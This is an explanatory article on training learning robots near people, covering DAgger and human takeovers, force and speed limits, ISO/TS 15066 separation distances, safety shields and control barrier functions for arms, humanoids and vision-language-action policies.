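# Training robots around people through interventions, corrections and reset-free learning

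## Why robots keep learning after deployment, and who is at risk while they do

A learning robot gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers usually begin the training in a laboratory or a simulator. Learning after deployment means training continues where the robot works. A person steps in when the robot makes a mistake, a record of what the person did is added to the training data, and some robots also practise by trial and error. This creates a safety problem that laboratory training mostly avoids, because people not involved in the training may be within the robot's reach.

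One reason to accept that problem is that no training set covers every home. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, argues that pre-training will not be enough for robots in unstructured places full of people, because they will meet unfamiliar situations and their users will want different things. *π∗0.6*, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), adds that a robot that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and that practice in deployment lets it correct the mistakes it actually makes. There is also a commercial motive. The San Francisco start-up Tau Robotics sells cleaning visits by humanoids that people pilot remotely and trains later, more independent models on the recordings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

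### An arm, a table and some terms

A robot arm mounted beside a kitchen table might have to move plates and cups into a tray while people walk past. Its policy is the learned program that maps what the arm senses to what it does next. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the laid table to success, failure or a time limit. A reset is the work of laying the table again after each episode, which somebody has to do.

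The simplest way to train the policy is to have a person drive the arm through the task with a joystick or a virtual-reality controller (teleoperation), record the camera images and the person's commands, and fit a model that predicts the commands from the images. This is called behaviour cloning, and it is supervised learning with the person's actions as the right answers. Collecting the demonstrations takes a lot of labour. The Los Angeles Times, in *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), profiled a man who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. The largest cloned policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction ("clear the table but leave the wine glasses") into movements. Amin and colleagues describe a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence pre-trained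 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded answer with a score. The designer defines a reward, which is a number attached to each step or to the outcome. For the arm, it might be minus one for every step until the table is clear, with a large penalty for failure. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and the aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. Because the reward for a good early move may come much later, many methods also train a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from the current situation. Amin and colleagues trained one that predicts roughly how far the robot is from finishing, so its output drops when the robot fumbles. Comparing the value before and after an action shows whether the action helped.

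A policy trained this way must also explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Exploration can uncover a faster grip that no demonstrator used, but while exploring, the robot can also swing its arm through a space where someone is about to put a hand.

### How small mistakes grow

A cloned policy learns from the situations its teacher got into, and a good teacher stays out of trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out what follows. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in situations like the teacher's, and an episode lasts T steps. The chance of at least one error is then at most about Tε. After the first error the arm may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, with a cup tipped against the gripper, say, and in the worst case every remaining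 step goes wrong as well, which costs up to T more. Multiplying the two gives the bound, where J is expected total cost and a single step costs at most 1:

J(cloned policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

If the arm picks ten actions a second and errs once in ten thousand steps, a thirty-second episode has T = 300 and the extra cost can reach 9. For a one-minute episode, it can reach 36. Doubling the episode length quadruples the maximum extra cost, and Ross and colleagues point to problems where the extra cost does grow quadratically.

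In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone to fly between trees from a pilot's examples. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the examples showed straight flight with trunks off to the side. The learned controller was imperfect and flew the drone closer to a trunk than the pilot ever had, where it needed a hard turn that the examples did not contain.

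### DAgger: asking the expert where the learner goes

The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the kitchen arm it would run as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs the arm. For every situation the arm reaches, good or bad, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
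3. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds they keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert now labels the tipped cup, because the learner tipped it. With enough rounds, a number that grows nearly in proportion to the length of the task, the bound becomes

J(DAgger policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

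Here ε′ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert acts correctly from then on. With u = 5 and the same error rate as before, the term that grows with T is 0.15 for the thirty-second episode and 0.3 for the one-minute episode. However, ε′ can exceed ε because recovering from a mistake is harder to learn than avoiding one.

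The bound depends heavily on u. If the arm nudges a cup two centimetres off course, u is small because the expert can nudge it back. But if the cup falls and breaks, the expert can't restore it. In the worst case, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again. The linear guarantee therefore assumes that someone can undo the robot's mistakes, which isn't true of an injury to a passer-by.

In a racing game, Ross and colleagues found that extra laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned driver at all, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. The DAgger driver stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each. Its earlier falls did no harm because the game put the kart back in the middle of the road.

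*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that error need not grow quadratically with episode length. With a suitable training loss, a deterministic expert, one policy shared across all time steps and a model class that contains the expert's policy, cloning also achieves linear growth, and querying the expert interactively cannot improve on this without further assumptions. But the proof requires the learner to match the expert's choices exactly most of the time, which is feasible for discrete actions such as chess moves but not for continuous ones such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that on some continuous-action tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with episode length, even when the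 physical system damps out disturbances by itself. This is a worst-case result, and Foster and colleagues had seen no effect of episode length in a simulated walking task with continuous actions.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two other ways around the exponential result, neither of which requires querying an expert repeatedly. The first is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a short sequence of movements and carries it out without consulting its sensors again. This suffices when the underlying system is stable, as it typically is for an arm whose low-level controllers track position commands. The second is to add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings include small recoveries. Both methods have drawbacks beside a busy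 table. At ten actions a second, a policy executing a chunk of eight goes most of a second without checking its sensors. A child could reach for a cup in that time, and the arm would not respond unless another part of the system stopped it.

So the square law alone is a weaker argument for corrections than it seemed in 2010. A better argument may be that the operator and the policy have different information. In simulated tasks with this mismatch, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that performance depends strongly on episode length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. It attributes this more to the learner's inability to represent what the expert does than to a shortage of examples. For example, a person in the kitchen may slow the arm after hearing footsteps behind the camera. A policy that has only the camera can't learn to do that from any number of recordings, but letting it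 run will at least show where it goes wrong.

### The coin toss, and why it suits a game better than a kitchen

DAgger's early policies perform badly and spend their time in situations that a competent policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert share control during data collection. At each time step, the machine executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β. Typically β starts at 1 and shrinks each round, and the theory requires its average across rounds to approach zero.

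This is harmless when the expert is a planning program in a video game, but alarming when the expert is a human controlling a heavy arm. Suppose β is 0.5 and the operator pulls the arm back from somebody's elbow. The arm follows the operator's commands on about half of the next ten time steps and the faulty policy on the rest. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this switching feels to people like a lag in the controls, that they respond by overcorrecting, and that alternating between two controllers can destabilise a machine that either controller alone would have kept steady. In their driving simulations, DAgger became erratic in later rounds, as β fell. They suspected that the drivers' labels were getting worse, but did not test that directly.

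Setting β to zero removes the coin, but the expert then gives commands that the machine never carries out. The drone's pilot, whose joystick did not control the drone, tended to turn too hard and react late. The researchers therefore drew his command as a line on the video and let him label the flight afterwards at a third of the speed. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot study of after-the-fact labelling in which ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster. With 60 trajectories each, policies trained on DAgger-style labels succeeded 40% of the time, against 60% for policies trained on ordinary teleoperated demonstrations. With ten participants and one task, the study cannot settle which method is better in general, but it does show that the perfect expert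 assumed in the theorem is a poor model of a person.

### Three families of methods

Later methods mostly keep DAgger's central idea of collecting data where the learner goes, but drop the random choice between human and policy control. In the first family, of which HG-DAgger is the standard example, the operator takes full control when the policy errs (a takeover), and the policy learns to imitate what the operator then did. A second family, which includes the system of Amin and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning to the takeovers, so the robot learns from its own successes and failures as well as from human corrections. Reset-free reinforcement learning reduces the time people spend resetting the scene. The arm learns to put the cups back as well as to clear them, so it can practise with few visits from anyone. But the person who used to lay the table also watched the arm, so fewer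 visits mean less supervision.

### Who is present, and what can go wrong

A person can have one or more of four roles. The operator watches the robot and can take control of it, on site or remotely. A safety driver is on site to stop the robot or bring it under control, whatever the operator is doing. The user is the person the robot works for. A bystander is anyone within the robot's reach or path who is not controlling it, including a user when someone else is the operator, such as a customer in the kitchen with a remotely piloted cleaning robot.

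Kelly and colleagues separated two of these jobs in their trials with a real car. One person supplied the training data by driving with an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout. The parked cars it had to avoid were simulated. The team halted the test when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the test area. This protected the pedestrians, but the car learned nothing about driving near them. Baraka and colleagues observe that studies of interactive robot learning often take place in laboratories, and that there has been little research on how a robot should deal with people who aren't involved in teaching it.

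The harms fall into three kinds: task failure, when the job does not get done; damage to objects or to the robot itself; and injury to a person. On one of Tau's cleaning visits, the robot left taps dripping, which is a task failure, and knocked items over, which is damage if anything breaks.

A robot that fails less at its task does not necessarily injure people less, so these three should not be treated as degrees of the same thing. If an arm clears every plate from a table but hits someone's wrist on the way, it has still succeeded by any reward that measures only the state of the table. A robot can also hurt someone when it is neither malfunctioning nor learning. After a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, engineers maintained that it had been working as intended (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

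Every method of training a robot near people therefore raises the questions of what protects bystanders while the policy is still wrong and what failure data the method needs in order to improve. Failure data are records of things that went wrong or were about to. Safety and the need for failure data conflict, as the drone flights showed. DAgger calls for expert labels in every situation the learner reaches, including the last moments before a crash. But for safety, Ross and colleagues kept the drone on a light tether and let the pilot take over or force a landing, so the training data came only from a region the pilot judged safe. They say DAgger's guarantee still holds, provided that a policy able to stay inside that region can be learned.

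## Limiting speed, force and distance before learning starts

The drone's tether worked no matter how badly the drone flew. A robot arm beside a kitchen table needs the same kind of protection before anyone lets it explore. Some protections limit the arm's force or speed and need no information about nearby people. Others keep the arm away from people, so they depend on sensors that can detect a person in time.

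### A soft arm can still hit hard

A learned policy rarely drives the motors itself. Several times a second it outputs a target position for the gripper, and a much faster low-level controller moves the arm towards that target. In impedance control, the controller makes the gripper behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to the target:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × velocity

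The arm therefore gives way when something blocks it. But a spring pulls hard if the policy stretches it far enough. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target half a metre behind somebody's forearm, the arm would press with 500 N. Engineers prevent this by clipping the target, which means that the controller never lets it get more than a set distance, say 1 cm, ahead of the gripper. The steady push then cannot exceed

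1,000 N/m × 0.01 m = 10 N

This force limit is about the weight of a litre of milk, and the policy cannot raise it. HIL-SERL, a system that adds reinforcement learning to human takeovers, uses this type of controller.

The 10 N cap covers slow pushing but not impact. Suppose the gripper meets a hand at 0.5 m/s. Its effective mass, meaning the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, is 3 kg, and the flesh and the gripper's padding together compress like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the hand is against the table and cannot move away, the contact has to absorb all the kinetic energy, so ½mv² = ½kx², where x is the compression. The peak force is kx, which works out as

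F = v√(mk) = 0.5 × √(3 × 25,000) ≈ 137 N

The clip does little to prevent this. Ignoring damping, a force of 10 N accelerates a 3 kg mass to 0.5 m/s in less than 4 cm. The contact force peaks about 17 milliseconds after the first touch, long before a policy that acts ten times a second can choose another action.

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes 50 N as the limit for comfortable contact with a hand. With the figures above, the arm would have to stay below 0.18 m/s to keep within that limit. The force is lower if the hand is free to recoil. For a hand weighing 0.5 kg, the same collision peaks at about 52 N. The worst place for a hand is therefore between the gripper and something solid. The clip limits force only at the gripper. Nearer the base, the same motor torques act over a shorter lever and can press harder, for instance where the arm's elbow pins someone against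 a cupboard.

Some controllers adjust their stiffness while they run. Mulkana and colleagues object that these controllers give no formal bound on force or energy, and that engineers typically have to retune them for different people and objects.

### Distance and force in the industrial standards

Factories had to protect people from moving robot arms before learned policies arrived, and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 describes how. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, list its four modes: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. A robot that moves by itself among people needs one of the last two. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before hitting anyone. Power and force limiting permits contact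 but keeps the force and pressure below limits that differ by body region.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates these requirements, according to The Robot Report. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists three types of collaboration in the new edition, and the monitored stop is not among them. It also says that very weak robots are now a separate class, with lighter requirements for their control systems.

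The specification calculates the required separation as a sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, S_r how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s its braking distance. C allows for a person reaching into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. Take an arm moving at 0.5 m/s that needs 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, over a braking distance of 0.08 m, with 0.2 m for the last three terms together:

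S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.97 m

The specification assumes a person moves at 1.6 m/s if their speed is not measured. Bricher and Müller note that this assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s at distances under half a metre.

The person's own movement makes up two thirds of the total. Slowing the arm helps mostly because a slower arm stops sooner, leaving the person less time to come closer. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the distance falls to about 0.65 m. Slow sensing increases the distance by 0.21 m for each extra tenth of a second of reaction time. Almost all the uncertainty is also in the person's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the robot's position error, typically 0.1 mm, as negligible, but allows for a coarse scanner and for errors in aligning its scans when locating the person.

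Anyone sitting at the kitchen table is within 0.97 m of the arm, so the arm would stay stopped throughout dinner. Bricher and Müller avoid this by combining the two modes. A depth camera and a neural network locate the person or individual body parts, and when someone comes too close, the robot slows to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits. In a screwing task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. They measured delays by flashing a light bulb in front of the camera, but certification would require worst-case reaction times that include hardware faults.

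Power and force limiting is hard to apply to a robot that is learning. Installers usually determine the forces in advance for given poses and speeds, and often then hold the robot to the lowest admissible speed everywhere. This keeps the robot within the limits but, as Bricher and Müller point out, can make it much less efficient. However, a policy that explores has no fixed list of poses to check, so a single low speed limit may be the only defensible choice.

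The standard is also not meant for homes. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare and uses where "the public or non-working adults have access" from ISO 10218-2, the part on robot applications. The formulas are still physically sound in a kitchen, but the assumptions behind the constants need to be checked again, because a toddler may grab at a gripper when a trained machine operator would not.

### Why a penalty for collisions is not enough

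A designer could instead penalise the policy for each collision and let it learn to keep clear. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formulation, which maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. Because this limits only the average, a policy that hits someone once in a thousand episodes is acceptable if a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.001. A common training method also raises the penalty only when the policy exceeds the limit, so it needs violations to learn from. A stricter formulation requires the cost to stay below its limit at every time step, and Kushwaha and colleagues observe that designers often enforce it with a filter outside the policy.

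A shield is such a filter, a separate module that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes any that break a safety condition. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built shields for small grid worlds. For each move from each square, their software calculates the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield forbids moves whose probability is above a chosen threshold, but if every move is above it, the shield permits the least risky one. In a world with slippery tiles beside lava, the agent without a shield learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

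The calculation needs a complete model of a small environment, and nobody can list every position of a jointed arm and a person. So for real robots, designers choose a simpler condition that a computer can check in milliseconds.

### Always keeping a way to stop

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, check whether the arm can still stop in time. Their shield is a form of speed and separation monitoring that runs 250 times a second, while the learning agent chooses a new goal for the joints only five times a second. Each check works like this:

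1. The shield plans a short piece of the motion towards the agent's goal, followed by braking to a complete stop (a failsafe trajectory).
2. It calculates all the space the person's body could occupy before the arm has stopped, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. If the arm and that space never overlap, the arm carries out the short piece. If they do, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

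The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it moves only when it has a verified way to come to rest again. So it stays safe indefinitely, however bad the agent is.

This holds only if the system can measure the position of every joint in the person's body to within a known error, for example by motion capture. The basic version also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. A kitchen has no motion-capture system. Thumm and Althoff say that light curtains would also work, but the robot would have to move more cautiously.

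The shield was tested only in simulation, using one recording of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. Each episode shifted the recording by up to 20 cm in position and one second in time. Without the shield, the agent hit the simulated person in about 20% of episodes, or about 1,200 collisions in a training run of 6,000 episodes. A large penalty for collisions did not improve its training. With the shield, the arm never hit the person while moving. The agents trained with and without the shield both ended up reaching about 65% of their goals. In roughly 10% of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. The tests counted this as safe, though it might not be if the gripper were holding a knife.

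### When stopping is not safe

The induction fails for a robot that has to balance. An arm bolted to a table can stop at almost any moment, but a walking humanoid in mid-stride has its weight ahead of the standing foot, so it topples if its joints freeze and collapses if its motors lose power. The Unitree G1, a fairly small humanoid, is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre releases around 200 joules, while the 3 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s carries less than 0.4 joules. The falling body can also hit a bystander more than a metre from its feet, beyond the 0.97 m that was enough for the arm. An emergency stop for such a robot has to keep the balance controller running while the robot comes to a halt, and the stopping distance has to include the steps it takes to do so.

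Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, leave balance to the robot's existing walking controller and change only the velocity they command it to follow. Their tool is a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not; here it depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The ordinary condition on each step is

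h(next position) ≥ α · h(current position), with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.9, the safety margin may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per step, so the robot can approach a person but must slow down as it gets closer.

A humanoid does not follow velocity commands exactly, so Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of walking with each of two controllers and trained a model to predict how far the motion differs from the command and how much this difference varies. They then required the condition to hold for the expected value of h, which gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. The user chooses α to get the desired bound.

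The bounds for successive intervals add up. In the simulations, an interval of ten steps lasts a tenth of a second, so a bound of 0.1% per interval reaches 100% after 100 seconds, and the proof guarantees little about a walk that lasts an afternoon. That does not make a collision likely, and the simulated robot left the safe region much less often than the bound allowed.

The robot finds people with a laser scanner. It groups nearby points into obstacles and treats each as an upright cylinder 0.3 m in radius, so an outstretched arm extends beyond the cylinder. The condition uses the obstacle's current position and does not account for how fast a pedestrian is walking. It also covers only distance along the ground, so it neither limits what the robot's arms do nor prevents falls.

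In tests with fixed obstacles, the humanoid got past without contact. With an ordinary barrier function that ignored the tracking errors, it either collided or took almost twice as long. Outdoors, an operator with a joystick steered the robot straight at people, or let it stand until they came too close. The robot avoided them, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many encounters there were, so the outdoor test does not establish a collision rate.

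### When contact is the task

A robot that takes a screw from someone's palm has to touch the palm, so a rule that forbids contact is useless. Mulkana and colleagues limit the gripper's kinetic energy instead:

½mv² ≤ 0.30 J

For a mass of 0.93 kg, the energy cap allows a speed of about 0.8 m/s. When the policy commands a higher speed, the shield scales it down without changing the direction. The limit is more robust than any distance rule because it does not depend on locating the person. The policy does need the hand's position, but an error in that position cannot raise the energy cap.

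They trained the policy in simulation with a reward that included the contact force. When the policy was rewarded only for reaching the hand, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 N. Adding a term for force cut this to 13%, and further terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand cut it to 0.2%. They then tested the policy, with its shield, on twelve participants. All 360 handovers stayed below 10 N, and 95% stayed below 7 N.

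The energy cap does not guarantee that the force stays below 50 N, although Mulkana and colleagues present it that way. An energy E can produce a peak force of √(2Ek), where k is the contact stiffness. With the 25,000 N/m from the earlier example, 0.30 J allows about 122 N against a hand that cannot move. To guarantee 50 N, the cap would have to be 0.05 J, or 0.33 m/s with the same mass. The low measured forces are useful data, but they were probably low largely because the policy had already learned to approach gently. They don't show how well the cap would limit force with an untrained policy. The participants had also agreed to take part, were told to be cautious and sometimes moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup, none of which can be expected of a bystander.

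### Checking the next few movements of a VLA

Training large vision-language-action models (VLAs) on safe demonstrations may not make a shield unnecessary. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation, with tasks that include avoiding clutter on a table and avoiding a hand that holds an object. On the hardest hand-avoidance level, training a VLA called π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations per task lowered its collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. A conventional motion planner with direct access to the positions of everything in the scene had no collisions.

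*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a geometric check between the VLA and the robot. A vision-language model works out from the instruction which object the robot should pick up and where to put it, and segmentation software finds the points that belong to the object and its destination in a depth camera's point cloud. The gripper may touch those points, and all others count as obstacles. The check then predicts where the gripper and anything it carries will be over the next five actions, and lets the robot carry out only the actions before the first one that would bring either within 6.67 cm of an obstacle. If the very first action is too close, the arm backs away and the check runs again.

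They ran the safety-trained π0.5 that Cui and colleagues had released through 900 simulated episodes. Without the shield, it broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of them. The shield reduced this to 6.1%, while an adapted version of *VLSA* (2025), an earlier safety layer that uses barrier functions, reduced it to 37.7%. However, the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task without a violation hardly changed, from 25.3% to 25.6% with the shield. The shield mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks, which is much safer for bystanders but still leaves the user's task undone. About two thirds of the shielded episodes ended with no violation and no success.

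The 52.6% figure warrants caution because the two groups report very different results for Cui and colleagues' safety-trained π0.5. On the easiest table-clutter level, Cui and colleagues report a collision rate of 2.7%, while Wang and colleagues count violations in 69.3% of episodes. On the hardest hand-avoidance level, the figures are 10.0% and 80.7%. Different ways of counting cannot fully explain the gap, because both groups count a success only if there was no violation, yet their success rates on the easiest clutter level are 58.0% and 17.3%. Their test settings must differ in some other way. The comparison with and without the shield is more trustworthy than either group's absolute figures because it was made under one set of conditions.

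Wang and colleagues placed an obstacle in the way of a real arm running a policy trained without obstacles. The policy alone completed none of 20 runs without contact, and with the shield it completed all 20. The obstacle was an object, though, and a person would probably be much harder to avoid. Of the 6.67 cm, about 1.5 cm is a margin and the rest allows for the largest displacement over five actions. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers the whole 6.67 cm in 42 milliseconds, and the perception step alone takes 171 milliseconds. The check can therefore keep a robot from driving into a hand resting on the table, but it can't prevent a collision with a hand that moves in quickly.

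It also depends on correct segmentation. This is hard when a person's hand is wrapped around the cup that the robot should pick up, because the gripper is allowed to touch the cup's points but not the hand's. Some evaluations leave out perception. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacle positions directly from the simulator to study control separately. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a buyer can learn little from the results about how the method would work with a camera in a kitchen.

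### What a shield does to learning

Suppose the robot's policy proposes moving its arm through someone's forearm, and the shield stops it. The next camera image shows a stationary robot arm and an unhurt person. If the training data pair that image with the proposed action, the value function learns that moving through a forearm leads to a harmless pause. The usual advice is therefore to train on the executed action, which was to stop. The data are then correct but don't show that the proposed action was bad, so a designer may want to add a small penalty each time the shield intervenes.

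An exception to this advice is Thumm and Althoff's training procedure, which stores the agent's own action even when the shield has overridden it. Each action is a goal for the joints, and the shield alters the movement towards that goal, so it would be hard to identify a single goal that the arm executed. Storing the agent's own action is consistent if one treats the shield as part of the environment. The agent then correctly learns that steering at people achieves nothing. But what it learns is valid only for an arm with that shield. If someone removes the shield after training because the policy seems well behaved, the arm may move straight towards a person, because doing so never had a bad result during training.

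Storing the executed action also causes a problem for algorithms that learn only from actions the current policy chose, because the policy didn't choose the shield's replacement. Pranger and Könighofer warn that correcting actions after the agent has chosen can bias learning. They also offer a shield that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so it always executes the action it chose. This works best with a short list of possible actions, but a robot arm has a continuous range.

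Shields also make robots slower and less precise. Mulkana and colleagues' energy cap sometimes lengthened the approach and suppressed small corrections near the target, and only half of the test reaches ended within 1 cm of it. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, a stricter risk limit reduced the distance covered.

Shielding can hinder or help exploration. With random goals, Thumm and Althoff's unshielded agent learned slightly faster than the shielded one. But when the person was directly in the arm's path, the unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training. Each collision ended the episode, and the agent never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent's episodes lasted long enough for it to find a way around the person.

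A working shield also keeps the policy from experiencing anything beyond the boundary, so the policy never learns from contact with a person and has no learned caution if a sensor fails. The interventions could partly make up for this, since each one records a situation and an action that might have hurt somebody. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their training set contains only safe demonstrations, and they name the labelling of unsafe events as future work. A log of blocked actions would supply unsafe examples without an injury, though only for dangers that the shield's sensors detected.

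## Collecting takeovers and training the policy to imitate them

A person watching the arm can notice dangers that a shield's sensors miss, such as a glass standing too near the edge of the table, and can also show the arm what to do about them. HG-DAgger turns such rescues into training data by putting a human gate in place of DAgger's coin toss. For the kitchen arm, the procedure of Kelly and colleagues would run as follows:

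1. The operator demonstrates the task, and the engineers clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. That policy runs the arm while the operator watches.
3. When the operator thinks the arm has got into an unsafe situation, they take over, steer it back to a safe one and then return control to the policy.
4. The system stores what the policy's sensors registered and what the operator did during the takeover. It discards the policy's own actions.
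5. The engineers add the new recordings to all the earlier ones, train the next policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

As an equation, the action that the arm carries out is

action = g(x) × π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) × π_N(o)

Here π_H(x) is the operator's action and π_N(o) is the policy's. The gate g(x) is 1 if the operator considers the situation x unsafe and 0 otherwise. It stays at 1 for the whole takeover, so the operator has full control of the arm while, for example, pulling it back from somebody's elbow. The operator can react to the whole situation x, while the policy has only its sensor readings o.

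The data depend on who is watching and how fast they react, because nobody writes down which situations are safe. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. A kitchen can be such a setting, because no operator reacts fast enough to soften a collision that has already begun, so the speed and force limits have to stay on while the operator supervises.

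### Measuring the policy's doubt

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate where the finished policy would be unreliable. Their policy is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The doubt d is a single number for this disagreement, calculated from the variance v of each output across the networks:

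d(o) = √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

Suppose three networks in a car propose steering angles of 1°, 2° and 3° and speeds of 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0 m/s. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the doubt is about 1.03. If the angles are instead 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.1° and the speeds are equal, the doubt falls to 0.01. The doubt also depends on the units, and with angles in radians, steering would add almost nothing to it.

The system logs the doubt at the start of every takeover and sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log. For eight takeovers with doubts of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80, 0.50, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.26, the threshold is (0.30 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.28. The system uses only the late takeovers because the policy was by then most like the final one. The operator made the last takeover at a doubt of 0.26, so an alarm set at 0.28 would have missed it. Any threshold that is an average is likely to miss some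 takeovers this way. The alarm can also miss a problem when the networks agree but are all wrong, for instance about a child the camera does not show.

### What the driving experiment showed

The task was to drive along a two-lane, one-way road and weave between stationary cars about 30 m apart. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavior cloning all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then trained for five more rounds, each adding about 2,000 labels. HG-DAgger needed fewer labels in its last round because its policy had largely learned to avoid unsafe situations. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

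Kelly and colleagues then tested the threshold by starting the simulated car in situations where doubt was below or above it. Below the threshold, the collision rate was 12 times lower, with one collision in about 1,650 m instead of one in about 130 m. The road-departure rate was 20 times lower. However, the starting positions came from a strip 12 m wide and the road was only 6 m wide, so some of the high-doubt starts may have been off the road.

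They also trained and tested policies on a real car, with these totals:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. Zero collisions over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for statistical conclusions and show only that the method deserves more real-world testing.

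The collisions were with simulated cars. The expert took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The safety driver and the halts for pedestrians also protected people nearby, so the experiment is not evidence that an operator's takeovers alone would have protected them.

### How much a takeover should count

HG-DAgger discards most of what the robot does. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that this can change the policy's behaviour so much between rounds that it starts making new mistakes in places where nobody has yet corrected it. Their alternative, intervention-weighted regression, keeps the policy's own actions and draws equally many training samples from each source:

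loss = mean error on takeover samples + mean error on the policy's own samples

If the operator controlled the arm for 1,000 of 10,000 steps, each takeover step counts nine times as much as one of the policy's own steps. The extra weight makes sense because operators tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as lowering a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of movements works. Training on the policy's own steps keeps its behaviour stable elsewhere.

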